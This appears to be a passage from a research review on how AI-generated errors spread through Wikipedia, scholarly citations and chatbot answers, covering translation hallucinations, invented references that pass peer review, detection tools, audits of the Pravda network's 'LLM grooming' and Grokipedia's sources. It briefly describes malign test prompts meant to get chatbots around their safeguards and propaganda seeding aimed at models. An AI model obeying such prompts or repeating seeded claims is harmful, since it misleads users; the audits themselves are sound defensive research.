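Some of these articles had probably been online for two years or more, since the detector flagged articles dating back to the period after ChatGPT's launch in late 2022 and staff reviewed them in summer 2025. When staff proposed the worst ones for deletion, other editors sometimes removed the proposal. People also attach the wrong source to a sentence, and Wiki Education gives no figure for human-written articles checked in the same way, so it's hard to say how much worse AI is.

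Volunteers at WikiProject AI Cleanup, who have been removing AI text from English Wikipedia since 2023, report the same problem. One of the group's founders told 404 Media, for *The Editors Protecting Wikipedia from AI Hoaxes*, that they learned to recognise AI writing by producing similar text with ChatGPT and noting its stock phrases. Checking for stock phrases doesn't reveal citations that are real but irrelevant, such as those in the passage about the beetle *Estola albosignata*.

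### The translation errors

The best-documented batch of AI errors on Wikipedia came from a well-intentioned translation project. The Open Knowledge Association, a nonprofit, pays translators to use language models to bring articles from one language edition to another. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding 'Hallucinations' to Wikipedia Articles* describes what editors found when they checked the results. A draft about the La Bourdonnaye family of French nobles cited a page of a book for the family's origins, but that page didn't mention the family. An article on the French Senate election of 1879 had gained paragraphs cited to unrelated sources. Other translations had swapped sources or added unsourced sentences.

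Ilyas Lebleu, a founder of WikiProject AI Cleanup, found several of these errors by spot-checking the first few translations on the list, so the sample wasn't hand-picked. But 404 Media gives no error rate for the more than 1,500 articles the association says it has published.

These errors are surprising because translation should be one of the safer uses of AI. The original article is available to check against, and any added claim is a mistake. The translators also had instructions to check the AI's work. However, a job advertisement offered them $397 a month for up to 40 hours a week and listed an expected output of 5 to 20 articles a week. The association's president, Jonathan Zimmermann, said that it pays by the hour and has no fixed quota, but he accepted that some of the bad cases involved people who had published unusually fast.

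Editors decided to block any of the association's translators who receives four warnings about unsupported content within six months and then offends again. Other editors may then delete that translator's work without checking it first, which saves volunteers a lot of effort because they don't have to prove each error separately. The association now uses a second language model to compare each translation with the original. Zimmermann says this works well and doesn't replace human review. The second model could still miss errors if it tends to make the same ones as the first.

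### Rules and tools against AI text

In March 2026, English Wikipedia's editors voted 44 to 2 to adopt a guideline against using language models to write or rewrite articles. It makes exceptions for light copy-editing and translation, so the nonprofit's translators can continue their work. International Business Times UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026) reports that the aim is to protect a "purely human-written corpus". Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales told the news agency AFP that Wikipedia doesn't trust AI enough to let it edit articles directly, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, cofounder says* (2026).

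A ban only works if editors can tell who has broken it. The quickest remedy is a rule that lets administrators delete a page without the usual discussion if it was clearly machine-generated and nobody reviewed it. As 林 explains, valid signs include leftover chatbot replies, strange markup and references that don't exist. A high score from an AI detector isn't enough, nor is a single bad reference, which might be a typo or a dead link.

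These limits protect people from false accusations, but they also mean that the rule catches only careless users of AI. It applies to the invented sources found in a few of Wiki Education's flagged articles, but hardly at all to the unsupported claims found in most of them.

For less obvious cases, editors can report a suspected user to a noticeboard, where other volunteers look into it. One volunteer has built an AI tool that compares claims with their sources, but Lebleu says it makes mistakes. Since 24 September 2026, Wikipedia's visual editor has also warned people who paste in a long passage from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot or DeepSeek. The warning relies on hidden information copied along with the text, so it presumably doesn't appear if someone retypes the passage. The user can keep the text after giving a reason, and nothing in the process checks whether the text is true.

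Editors can also put a banner on a page to warn that it may contain AI text. Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Contextuality and Contradictions*, collected every use of this banner on English Wikipedia from October 2024 to September 2026 and counted 11,882 on 11,780 pages. The three most active of the 797 editors who placed them accounted for about 70%. If those three lost interest, much of the flagging might stop.

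About half of the banners came with a reason. The reasons became shorter over time, and a growing share just pointed to the noticeboard without naming anything wrong with the text. Morgenstern and colleagues also surveyed students, who thought that neutral, unemotional writing sounded like AI. Wikipedia editors were instead suspicious of enthusiasm and advertising language. That makes sense on a site that expects neutral writing, but it means that a false statement in a neutral tone attracts little suspicion.

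*WETBench* (2025), a test based on about 100,000 human and AI texts from Wikipedia in three languages, shows that AI text written for a specific editing task resembles human text more closely than an article generated from only a topic. So a paragraph that AI added to an old article is probably also harder for detection software to find than a whole new AI article, and it is more likely to appear on a page that people already trust.

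### Whether the defences work

The most encouraging evidence comes from Wiki Education, which in the second half of 2025 began checking its participants' edits with the AI-text detector Pangram almost as soon as they were made. When Pangram flagged text, the participant received an email, and staff removed the text from any live article until the participant could show where the source supported each claim. Based on the earlier trend, the organisation expected about 25% of participants to add AI text to articles that autumn, but only 5% did.

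The early warnings may explain much of this. Of 1,406 alerts, only 314 concerned live articles. The rest concerned drafts and exercises, so most people learned of the problem before publishing anything. Wiki Education's July update, *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), reports that the share of flagged work, drafts included, has fallen to just above 10%.

There was no control group, though, and the 25% is a projection. Wiki Education also says it can't tell how much AI text Pangram misses. Some participants may have stopped using chatbots, while others may have learned to disguise the output. The organisation brings in about 19% of English Wikipedia's new active editors, so most newcomers don't have paid staff watching their edits. According to the post, cleaning up the 178 articles took far more time than their authors had probably spent writing them, and volunteers who do the same work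 are unpaid.

Shi and colleagues mention another kind of evidence that automated help matters. When one of Wikipedia's anti-vandalism bots broke down for a while, editors took nearly twice as long to undo malicious edits. Bots now point editors to the exact sentence affected by vandalism or a retraction, but nothing yet does this for AI errors. Wiki Education says it wants a program that compares claims with sources across Wikipedia, but is still looking for ways to build one. Until then, the most useful lists may be lists of bad sources. LaLIST reports that the Wikimedia movement has started working with the news outlet Next. A bot could use Next's list of AI-generated French news sites to flag references to them, just as RetractionBot flags withdrawn papers.

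### Fewer readers and smaller Wikipedias

People who use chatbots have less reason to visit Wikipedia, and people who never visit can't correct its errors. Human traffic to the site has fallen by 8%, according to InternetUA's *Нема довіри. Вікіпедія не дозволить штучному інтелекту редагувати статті* (2026), and Wales called the fall "significant" but "not catastrophic". Researchers at King's College London examined predictions that AI would kill the site and "did not confirm the most alarmist scenario", but they think Wikipedia is still at risk (*Fears of Wikipedia's end overblown but challenges remain, warn researchers*).

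It is unclear how much a fall in readers would slow corrections. The retraction study suggests that the number of readers matters little for errors hidden in the references, so losing casual visitors may do less damage than losing a few dozen people who check sources. But new source-checkers start out as casual visitors, and a shortage of new checkers would take years to show.

Almost all of this evidence is about English Wikipedia, which has by far the most editors. Smaller editions have fewer people to write rules, run bots or read sources. Even on Chinese Wikipedia, which is not a small edition, the page for an AI clean-up project dates from 29 September 2026 and was still a placeholder a month later, and a second project was still only a proposal. Shi and colleagues cite research by Kharazian and others on the Croatian edition and its neighbours, which found that a handful of users can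 take control of a small Wikipedia and let misinformation persist. The correction rate for some errors could then be close to zero.

One possible protection is to hold back edits until an experienced user approves them. German Wikipedia introduced such a feature, Flagged Revisions, in 2008, but it never spread as widely as its supporters hoped, and Bayer and Clayoquot (2025) call its history "disappointing". A small edition would also struggle to find enough reviewers to approve every held edit.

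An overseer therefore shouldn't place the same trust in an English article and its counterpart in a smaller language. AI translation could also carry a mistake from English into twenty other editions that have fewer editors to catch it.

### No survival curve for AI errors

Nobody has yet measured how long AI errors last on Wikipedia the way Shi and colleagues did for retracted papers. To do that, researchers would need a set of claims they know to be false and AI-generated, along with the dates when each one appeared and was fixed. They would also have to include errors that nobody has noticed, which are the hardest to find and probably last the longest.

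The existing datasets each lack information needed to measure how fast Wikipedia corrects errors. Wiki Education knows which of its articles failed verification, but hasn't published how long the bad sentences stayed up or how many of them were false. Morgenstern and colleagues know when editors added banners but not when the suspicious text appeared, and they deliberately didn't ask whether the editors were right about it.

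Revert counts alone don't show how well Wikipedia corrects errors, because a low count could equally mean that the text was good or that nobody had read it. In a trial on Wikipedia's Android app, 256 editors published 2,125 machine-written short article descriptions, and other editors reverted only 20 of them, or about 1%, according to *Integrating Machine-Generated Short Descriptions into the Wikipedia Android App* (2026). In this case, the low rate probably does reflect decent quality, because an editor had approved each description and human graders gave them scores close to those of human-written ones.

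The number of errors online at any time depends heavily on which estimate of correction speed is used. Suppose AI adds 100 errors a month to an encyclopedia and nobody copies them. If editors fix half of those remaining every two days, roughly as fast as they corrected Magnus's fibs at first, about 10 errors will be online at any time. If the errors last as long as citations of retracted papers, the number will eventually reach about 6,400.

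## How many invented citations get past moderators and peer review

Anyone can edit a Wikipedia article, but a scholarly paper normally has to get past a moderator, or an editor and several reviewers, before readers see it. Invented citations are a good test of how well these checks stop AI errors. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), one of the largest such tests, estimates that four collections of papers gained 146,932 invented citations in 2025 and finds that moderators and journals let most invented citations through.

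### How to count invented citations without finding them

Zhao and colleagues collected 111 million references from 2.5 million papers dating from 2020 to 2025. Some of the papers came from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. The rest were preprints, which researchers post before peer review, from arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and the humanities).

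The team looked up each title in an index built from two scholarly databases and found a match for 95.1%. They then used an OpenAI model to remove entries that weren't academic works and repair titles the software had misread, which left 1.54% without a match. Finally, they searched Google Scholar for the remaining titles.

A real reference may have no match because it is an obscure report or because an error in its title kept the software from finding it. Zhao and colleagues therefore measured the share of references without a match before language models came into wide use, and count only the increase since then as invented. If 100 of every 10,000 references had no match in 2021 and 139 have none now, they would estimate that 39 per 10,000, or 0.39%, are invented, although nobody knows which of the 139 those are.

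The share without a match was stable until late 2022, and its steepest rise began in mid-2024. These are the estimates for August 2025:

| Collection | Invented share of all references | Invented citations that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The full-year figure of 146,932 assumes that the trends continued to December. Nearly two-thirds of August's total came from PubMed Central, where most papers have been peer reviewed.

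The method's main risk is that something other than AI-invented citations raised the number of failed matches. Authors may now cite more material that the databases don't cover, or AI may garble the titles of real works. The organisers of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, raised a similar possibility about bad references in the conference's papers. They suggested, in a statement quoted in the blog post *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), that some authors gave a language model a partial description of a citation and asked it for a formatted reference. AI still seems to be behind much of the increase. Zhao and colleagues found more failed matches in the arXiv subfields where authors write more with AI, and in individual papers with signs of AI writing.

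Overseers can't avoid most invented citations by avoiding the papers of a few careless authors, because the citations are spread thinly across many papers. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references had no match grew by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had no match grew by only 0.1 points. Badly affected papers increased more on SSRN, where the same two shares grew by 7.4 and 2.0 points. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) analysed 100 invented citations from NeurIPS 2025, which were in 53 different papers.

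A journal's reputation doesn't help much in predicting invented citations either. In PubMed Central, the least influential tenth of journals clearly had more of them, and the most influential tenth had fewer. Among the journals in between, the rate varied from 0.11% to 0.24% with no clear trend.

### What moderators and reviewers catch

Zhao and colleagues examined 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv had rejected. By August 2025, the rate of invented references in rejected manuscripts was 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. But arXiv rejects only a small share of submissions, and an estimated 78.8% of invented citations passed moderation.

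Moderation still does better than chance. If the 4.5 ratio held throughout, rejected manuscripts contained about 6% of all references, so rejecting papers at random would have stopped about 6% of the invented ones. The moderators stopped 21%, presumably because papers with careless references often have other faults.

To study peer review, the team traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions in PubMed Central. They estimate that 85.3% of the invented citations remained after peer review. At these rates, an invented citation that went through both moderation and peer review would have about a two in three chance of reaching a journal.

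The 85.3% only approximates the failure rate of peer review. It leaves out preprints that no journal accepted, so it misses any invented citations that reviewers stopped by rejecting the whole paper. On the other hand, authors may have cut some of the other 14.7% during revision without anyone realising the cited works didn't exist.

Defenders of moderation and peer review can reply that nobody asked moderators or reviewers to audit reference lists. Zhao and colleagues accept that arXiv's moderation isn't designed for this. Journal reviewers mostly judge methods and arguments, and a typical paper in PubMed Central has about fifty references. So the figures show what happens when nobody checks the references, not that checking fails. That's encouraging, because publishers can add a check. But overseers are wrong to take "peer-reviewed" as a sign that somebody verified the sources.

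Reviewers who miss invented citations probably also miss real citations that don't support the claims they are attached to. Wiki Education found that this was the usual fault in the AI-written Wikipedia articles it checked. Zhao and colleagues expect it to be more common than invented titles and harder to detect.

Editors sometimes catch invented citations. Maxim Topaz, who studies AI in health care at Columbia University, told the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily that a chatbot used to polish a commentary had added a citation to a work that didn't exist (*AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, 2026). Topaz checked every citation, but only the journal's editor questioned the invented one. The experience led Topaz to audit the biomedical literature. At the time of the audit, 98.4% of the papers with fabricated references had been neither corrected nor retracted, though many were recent and journals had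 had little time to act.

### Inventions that count as real once people copy them

In their last step, Zhao and colleagues search Google Scholar and accept a reference as valid if the search finds a clearly matching record or shows that several papers have cited a work with the same title. The second rule is sensible for old books and reports that appear online only in other people's reference lists, but it also accepts an invented work that several authors have copied. This weakness matters for the whole dispute about contamination.

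The study therefore counts invented works that nobody has copied and tends to miss the ones that spread. If 90 invented works appeared in one paper each and another 10 appeared in ten papers each, there would be 190 invented citations, but the rule would classify the 10 popular works as real and leave a count of 90. If each invented citation began to produce more than one new copy on average, this method would miss a growing share of them.

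Zhao and colleagues separately counted references that lead to no real publication but already appear on Google Scholar because other papers cite them. These have become much more common since 2024 in all four collections. An overseer who looks up a suspicious reference on Google Scholar may now find an entry with several citations and take it as confirmation that the publication exists.

Two authors could get the same invented citation from a chatbot, so the increase doesn't prove that authors copy them from one another. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* treats copying as an open question and suggests tracing distinctive invented citations from paper to paper.

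### Two audits of the same archive

Topaz and colleagues' audit, published as a letter to *The Lancet* in May 2026, also covers PubMed Central and shows a similar rise but far fewer invented citations. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that one paper in 2,828 cited a non-existent work in 2023, one in 458 did in 2025, and one in 277 did in the first seven weeks of 2026. Review articles, which doctors rely on when writing treatment guidelines, had a rate about 57% higher than other papers.

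Topaz's team found about 57 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in early 2026. Zhao and colleagues estimated that 0.27% of references were fabricated in August 2025, which comes to nearly 1,400 per 10,000 papers if each paper has roughly fifty references.

Much of this gap probably arises because Topaz's team checked only the 97.1 million references that had a DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication) or a PubMed number, and an invented reference may have neither. Practical Neurology also notes that the team estimated how many of its findings were correct but not how many fabrications it missed. Zhao and colleagues' estimate could be too high if ordinary failed matches have become more common. For biomedical papers, the true figure is probably between the two estimates. However, Topaz's team also searched Google Scholar for missing titles, so both audits may overlook invented references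 that other papers have already cited.

Estimates for computer science vary too. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 affected papers at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. According to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), an audit of the same conferences found a rise from 0.28% of papers in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025. The NeurIPS 2025 organisers' statement discusses a figure of 1.1% of papers with at least one incorrect reference, but Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), in *Phantom References*, estimate that about 5% of NeurIPS papers have at least two. They also count references with a substantially wrong list of authors, which may explain part of the difference.

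*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* made the largest correction. Its first version reported that 17% of the citations in 50 AI survey papers could not be traced. The second version, which took the references from the authors' source files instead of PDFs, found 13 fabrications among 9,012 references, or 0.14%. None of the 13 was among the citations counted in the original 17%. Eleven of the fabrications were in two papers, a much less even spread than Zhao and colleagues found, though the sample is very small.

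### Models rarely invent the same reference

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, tested whether different AI models invent the same references. Naser asked ten models, without search tools, for important papers on about a hundred topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI, then checked the resulting 69,557 citations against three databases. Based on these checks, the share of invented citations ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

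Naser then counted how many models had named each title.

| Models that named the title | Share of titles that matched a real work |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16.5% |
| 2 | 87.4% |
| 3 | 91.8% |
| 4 | 92.1% |
| 5 or more | 97% |

Of the titles that at least three models named, 95.6% were real. Asking one model the same question three times also helped separate real titles from invented ones. Of the titles that came up only once, 28.6% were real, compared with 88.9% of those that came up at least twice.

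The likely reason is that many models have the same real papers in their training data, while invented papers have no common origin. In the false-agreement formula, this means the models' errors overlap very little. This favours the manageability view, at least for invented references, because a second model or a database search will expose most of them, and thousands of different inventions aren't evidence for one another.

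The improvement from 16.5% to 95.6% is partly an artefact of strict matching, which treats a slightly garbled title as one that only one model named, even if the paper is famous. More than half of the citations that Naser classed as invented closely resembled a real work, and when Naser had another model check 75 of these, 71 were genuine. With a looser matching rule, the models' invention rates fall to between 9.3% and 23.8%. Agreement between models would almost certainly still help, but by less than the original improvement.

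Naser also left out the largest models and those with search tools. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* reports that search reduces invented citations but doesn't eliminate them. Search could also make agreement between models less informative, because if three models find the same invented work on Google Scholar, they may all cite it.

Even without search, the invented citations aren't fully independent of one another. *The AI 'Ghosts' Contaminating Academic Publishing* (Maiberg, 2026) describes imaginary researchers in the academic literature with names like Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen. Models may reuse the same imaginary people even when they make up different papers.

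The result may not carry over to plausible false facts. A reference has a long title, several authors, a journal and a year, and there are so many ways to make one up that two models will hardly ever invent the same one. There are usually fewer ways to get a fact wrong. Two models that both get a true-or-false question wrong always give the same answer. If both give the wrong year for a town's founding but are within ten years of the correct date, there are only twenty possible answers, so even random guesses would match about one time in twenty. The models would probably match more often, given how often models shared wrong answers in the research on correlated errors.

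False claims are also harder to check than invented citations, because databases list most scholarly papers but nothing comparable lists true statements about town councils or company histories.

### The reference checks of 2026

Checking references is cheap. Russinovich and colleagues put the cost at about four cents per paper for one conference's papers. Dealing with false alarms is the expensive part.

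In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five checking programs on 104 references from three documents; 33 of the references had problems. RefChecker, built by Russinovich and colleagues, caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 good references. Hallucinator, which had the second-fewest false alarms, missed 4 and wrongly flagged 28. In a typical set of 1,000 arXiv references, perhaps 4 are invented, and RefChecker's error rates would produce about 500 false alarms. Three documents are too few for a reliable rate, but larger audits also produced many false alarms. In computing education research, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) started with 464 suspicious references and confirmed 30 as invented.

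Conferences have therefore combined software with human checks. ICLR (2026), another large AI conference, ran a program on its submissions that also flagged citations of real papers, such as those whose foreign titles had been translated into English. At least three people looked at each flagged submission, and the organisers rejected every one with a confirmed invention. The chairs of ACL 2026, a language-technology conference, checked accepted papers and rejected more than 100 that cited non-existent work. Reviewers had already caught other such papers. The detection company GPTZero says its software will check every reference in every submission to EMNLP 2026, another conference in the field, and authors whose references can't be verified may lose the right to submit that year and the next.

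ArXiv relies more on deterrence. In May 2026 it announced a one-year ban for authors whose papers show clear signs of unchecked AI text, such as invented references. After the ban, some authors will have to pass peer review elsewhere before they can post freely again. Research integrity experts welcomed the policy but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). CERN Courier (2026) reports that arXiv uses a detection algorithm and takes complaints from readers. Its scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told the magazine that such tools go out of date quickly as AI improves and users adapt.

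*The Lancet* and its sister titles now screen submissions automatically for references that databases can't confirm. Sabine Kleinert, a deputy editor, told National Business Daily, in *追问“幽灵文献”* (2026), that the journals will reject a paper over inappropriate invented citations even after accepting it. She added that existing tools can't always recognise the most realistic invented citations.

Some of these invented citations are mixtures of real works. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* found nine of them. One cited the well-known AI paper "Self-Refine" with made-up authors and extra words in the title. It carried the real paper's arXiv number, so a program that only checked whether the number worked would have approved it.

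It's too early to say how much the new checks have achieved. In late November 2026, a headline in Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) suggested that hallucinated references "may be a thing of the past". Neither large audit can confirm that, because Zhao and colleagues' estimates end in August 2025 and Topaz's data in February 2026.

In October 2026, the Chinese journal *Science Technology and Engineering* announced bans of three to five years, or for life, for authors who fake references. According to ScienceNet's *人工智能虚构史料、伪造文献频现，多家期刊声明抵制* (2026), the journal's definition of faking includes citing a real work for something it doesn't say. Enforcing that part of the rule requires reading the cited work as well as checking that it exists.

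## Whether deployed AI systems favour reliable sources

In the manageability view, the second defence against AI errors that get past editors and reviewers is that chatbots and automated checkers take their evidence mostly from reputable sources. Researchers test this by asking commercial chatbots questions and recording the claims they make and the websites they cite.

The best-studied case concerns Russian propaganda rather than AI mistakes. The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that republish claims from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) cites an estimate that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, yet one of its English sites averaged only 955 visitors a month. Like a cheap AI-generated news site, the network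 has a huge automated output and hardly any readers. A system that gave much weight to a source's reputation would almost never rely on it.

### How one audit found 33% and another 5%

NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, took 15 false claims that the network had spread and wrote three prompts for each. The innocent prompt asks about the claim neutrally. The leading prompt assumes that the claim is true and asks for details. The malign prompt is designed to get the chatbot to produce misinformation, and sometimes includes instructions for evading its safeguards. NewsGuard gave all 45 prompts to ten chatbots. Its analysts rated 33.55% of the 450 responses as misinformation and 48.22% as debunking the claim. In the remaining 18.22%, the chatbot was noncommittal or declined to answer.

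Seven weeks after that report came out, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues put 13 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 (*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, 2025). They asked each chatbot every question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, which gave 416 answers.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Questions | 15 false claims, each in an innocent, a leading and a malign version | 13 yes-or-no questions |
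| What counted as a false answer | Repeating the claim, even with a caveat | Confirming the claim |
| False answers | 33.55% | 5% (21 of 416) |
| Answers linking to a Pravda site | 12% (56 of 450) | 8% (34 of 416) |

The wording of the questions probably explains much of the gap. One of NewsGuard's prompts was "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, was never available in Ukraine. Six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim as fact, many with links to Pravda articles. Alyukov and colleagues instead asked "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", and none of the 32 answers cited the Pravda network.

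NewsGuard's headline figure combines the results from innocent, leading and malign prompts. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* reported the figure without mentioning the three kinds of prompt. A third of the prompts were malign, so a set of chatbots that failed only under deliberate manipulation could still have scored 33%. The innocent prompts are the most relevant to oversight, because an overseer isn't trying to trick the system. The leading prompts also matter if the overseer asks a chatbot to explain a claim instead of asking whether it is true.

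Differences in how the two studies coded answers explain less of the gap. Alyukov's team found 20 answers that cited a Pravda site and either described "conflicting reports" or called the claim unverified. They didn't count these as false, but NewsGuard's analysts might have. Adding all 20 would raise the number of false answers from 21 to 41, about 10% of all answers. The share would still be far below NewsGuard's figure of a third, unless many answers without a Pravda link also repeated the claims with a caveat.

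Citation rates were similar in the two audits. Five of the 13 questions came from the earlier audit, and 14 of the 160 answers to those five (about 9%) linked to the network, compared with 12% in the earlier audit. Both results suggest that chatbots in early 2025 sometimes cited a notorious propaganda network when asked about its stories.

NewsGuard had a commercial interest in a high number, because it launched, alongside the audit, a service to protect language models from foreign influence operations. Alyukov and colleagues, whose own paper lists every question, also complain that NewsGuard didn't publish its full set of prompts, so the audit can't be repeated exactly.

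### False answers without Pravda links

The lower figure is also complicated by Gemini, which gave 14 of the 21 false answers in the second audit but never cited a Pravda site. Only four answers in the whole study used a Pravda link to support a false claim. Blocking the network would therefore have removed the cited evidence from four of the 21 false answers and left the other 17 unchanged.

Copilot had the opposite pattern. It gave 28 of the 34 answers that linked to the Pravda network, but only two of its answers were false. On three questions, all eight of its answers linked to the network. A chatbot can evidently retrieve a bad source and reject its claim, or repeat a false claim without showing a bad source. An overseer who judges an answer only by the sources it lists would distrust Copilot's correct answers and miss Gemini's errors.

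### Data voids

Alyukov and colleagues compared two explanations for the Pravda links. In the first, known as LLM grooming, propagandists flood the web with false claims so that language models absorb them in training or retrieve them in searches. In the second, the chatbot cites the network because of a data void, meaning it finds little else.

They tested this with three kinds of question. Three were broad questions that mainstream journalists had covered thoroughly, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine. Five were about details that appeared only in Pravda stories, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. The other five came from NewsGuard. The broad questions produced no Pravda links in 96 answers, and the rest produced 34 in 320. The team argues that if grooming had worked, links should have appeared for all three kinds of question.

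This is decent evidence that good coverage keeps the Pravda network out of answers, but gaps in coverage can't fully explain why chatbots cite it. All four chatbots faced the same gaps, and ChatGPT-4o and Gemini never cited Pravda. The chatbots could also choose whether to search, so some may have avoided bad sources by answering from memory. One of the questions that led to Pravda links was about a staged video of Ukrainian soldiers burning an effigy of Trump, a story that NewsGuard describes as widely debunked. Six of Grok-2's eight answers to that question cited the network even though good information existed.

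The study also can't fully separate the effect of an obscure topic from that of a close match with a Pravda story, because its most specific questions had both. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out that chatbots made up some of the false answers, though they found no invented web addresses and several chatbots made the same mistakes. They also can't rule out a campaign aimed at particular voids, although the Pravda sites seem to copy everything, whether or not other media cover it. They call their sample small and their topic narrow. In a brief extra test, Grok-3 supported false claims in 10% of its answers and Grok-2 in none, so results can differ even between versions of the same chatbot.

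For an overseer, the dispute over motives matters less than the lack of reliable pages. If the only page about a supposed laboratory in Armenia is false, a check will go wrong whether a propagandist planted it or an AI-written news site made it up. A search system can use reputation to choose a good page over a bad one, but only if a good page exists.

Overseers also most need help on obscure topics, because AI models make more mistakes there. Suppose an AI makes 900 claims about well-covered topics, of which 1% are false, and 100 claims about obscure ones, of which 20% are false. That makes 29 errors, 20 of them on obscure topics. Now suppose a search finds reliable evidence to check every well-covered claim and half the obscure ones. The search works for 95% of claims but catches only 19 of the 29 errors, about two-thirds. These numbers are invented, but any checker that tests its search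 tool on typical questions will likewise overestimate how many errors the tool catches.

Data voids, which are searches with few good results, do less damage if a fact-checking program recognises them. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search engines put warnings on these searches and pass the warnings on to chatbots. A fact-checking program that received a warning could then return "not enough evidence" instead of accepting the only page it found.

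### Russian state media in answers about the war

AI systems can cite unreliable outlets even on topics that journalists have covered at length. For *Talking points*, an audit by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek about five such topics: peace talks, NATO, war crimes, refugees and military recruitment in Ukraine. On each topic they asked a neutral question, a biased one and a malicious one that demanded material to support a fixed opinion, each in five languages. Nearly 18% of the 300 answers cited sources attributed to the Russian state, many of them under EU sanctions.

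The share also varied with the wording, from 11% for neutral questions to 18% for biased ones and 24% for malicious ones. Only two links in the audit led to the Pravda network, which fits the finding that broad questions rarely turn it up. State broadcasters such as RT are among the easiest outlets to recognise, yet about one neutral question in nine still led to a source of this sort.

Some of these citations were reasonable, since a good answer about obstacles to peace might well cite the Russian foreign ministry for the Russian position. The audit also counted sources without checking whether the answers were false. In a more troubling case, ChatGPT cited an Azerbaijani website's copy of an RT article alongside verified reports of alleged Ukrainian war crimes. A filter that blocked RT's own address would not have caught the copy.

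State sources appeared in nearly a quarter of answers on military recruitment but in very few on refugees, and Maristany de las Casas suggests that data voids may be one reason. The audit couldn't establish whether anyone was grooming the chatbots on a large scale. All three audits tested models from 2025, so their exact rates are a poor guide to the chatbots of late 2026.

### Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by AI

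Grokipedia is a more direct test of contamination, because the language model Grok writes and revises its articles and chooses their sources. Readers can only suggest changes. Elon Musk's company xAI launched the site on 27 October 2025 as an alternative to Wikipedia, which Musk considers politically biased. It started with about 885,000 articles and had more than 6 million by August 2026.

Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, downloaded nearly all of Grokipedia's launch articles and compared them with Wikipedia's. Of these, 56% carried a notice saying they were adapted from Wikipedia. Some articles without the notice also contained copied text. The entry on an Indian power station reproduced a typo, "Commissioned on 1996". But links to Wikipedia and its sister sites made up only about one in 100,000 of Grokipedia's citations.

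An overseer who finds a claim in both encyclopedias may therefore have only one source, and the list of references won't show this.

The articles that Grok rewrote more freely have weaker sources. Wikipedia's editors keep a list of outlets they consider unreliable and blacklist the worst. Among Grokipedia articles without the Wikipedia notice, 11.7% cited at least one blacklisted source, compared with 0.9% of the matching Wikipedia articles. This measure favours Wikipedia because its own editors wrote the list. Triedman also works part-time for Wikimedia Enterprise, a business connected to Wikipedia. However, outside ratings also favoured Wikipedia, with highly rated sites receiving 27.4% of its citations and 21.3% of Grokipedia's.

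These results describe Grokipedia's first version. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) found that the next version was much less wordy and warned that all earlier studies had used the first. An October 2026 revision of *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2025) used newer data, from September 2026, and classified nearly 600,000 citations in 1,000 pairs of articles on heavily edited topics. The share of academic sources was 2.7 times as high on Wikipedia, while the share of user-generated content, such as posts and personal blogs, was 4.9 times as high on Grokipedia. Grokipedia gave 22 citations per 1,000 words, compared with 34 on Wikipedia.

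This seems to contradict Triedman and Mantzarlis, who found more academic websites among Grokipedia's 100 most-cited sites than among Wikipedia's. One reason may be that the later study classified each cited work rather than the website hosting it. Wikipedia often cites scholarly books through Google Books or the Internet Archive, so a count of academic websites misses them. However, the later study measured only the type of each source, which doesn't establish whether the source is accurate.

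### How often Grokipedia is wrong

Few studies have checked Grokipedia's facts. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, compared Grokipedia with their own encyclopedia, which a language model wrote from memory. They used 1,000 heavily edited Wikipedia topics that Grokipedia also covers. Another model extracted up to ten claims from each article and compared them with evidence from Wikipedia and selected websites. In this test, their encyclopedia was more factual than Grokipedia, although its text resembled Wikipedia's only about half as closely as Grokipedia's did. However, Saeed and Razniewski designed both the test and the encyclopedia that did better on it.

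Checking Grokipedia against Wikipedia may make Grokipedia look more accurate than it is, because any mistake it copied from Wikipedia would pass the check.

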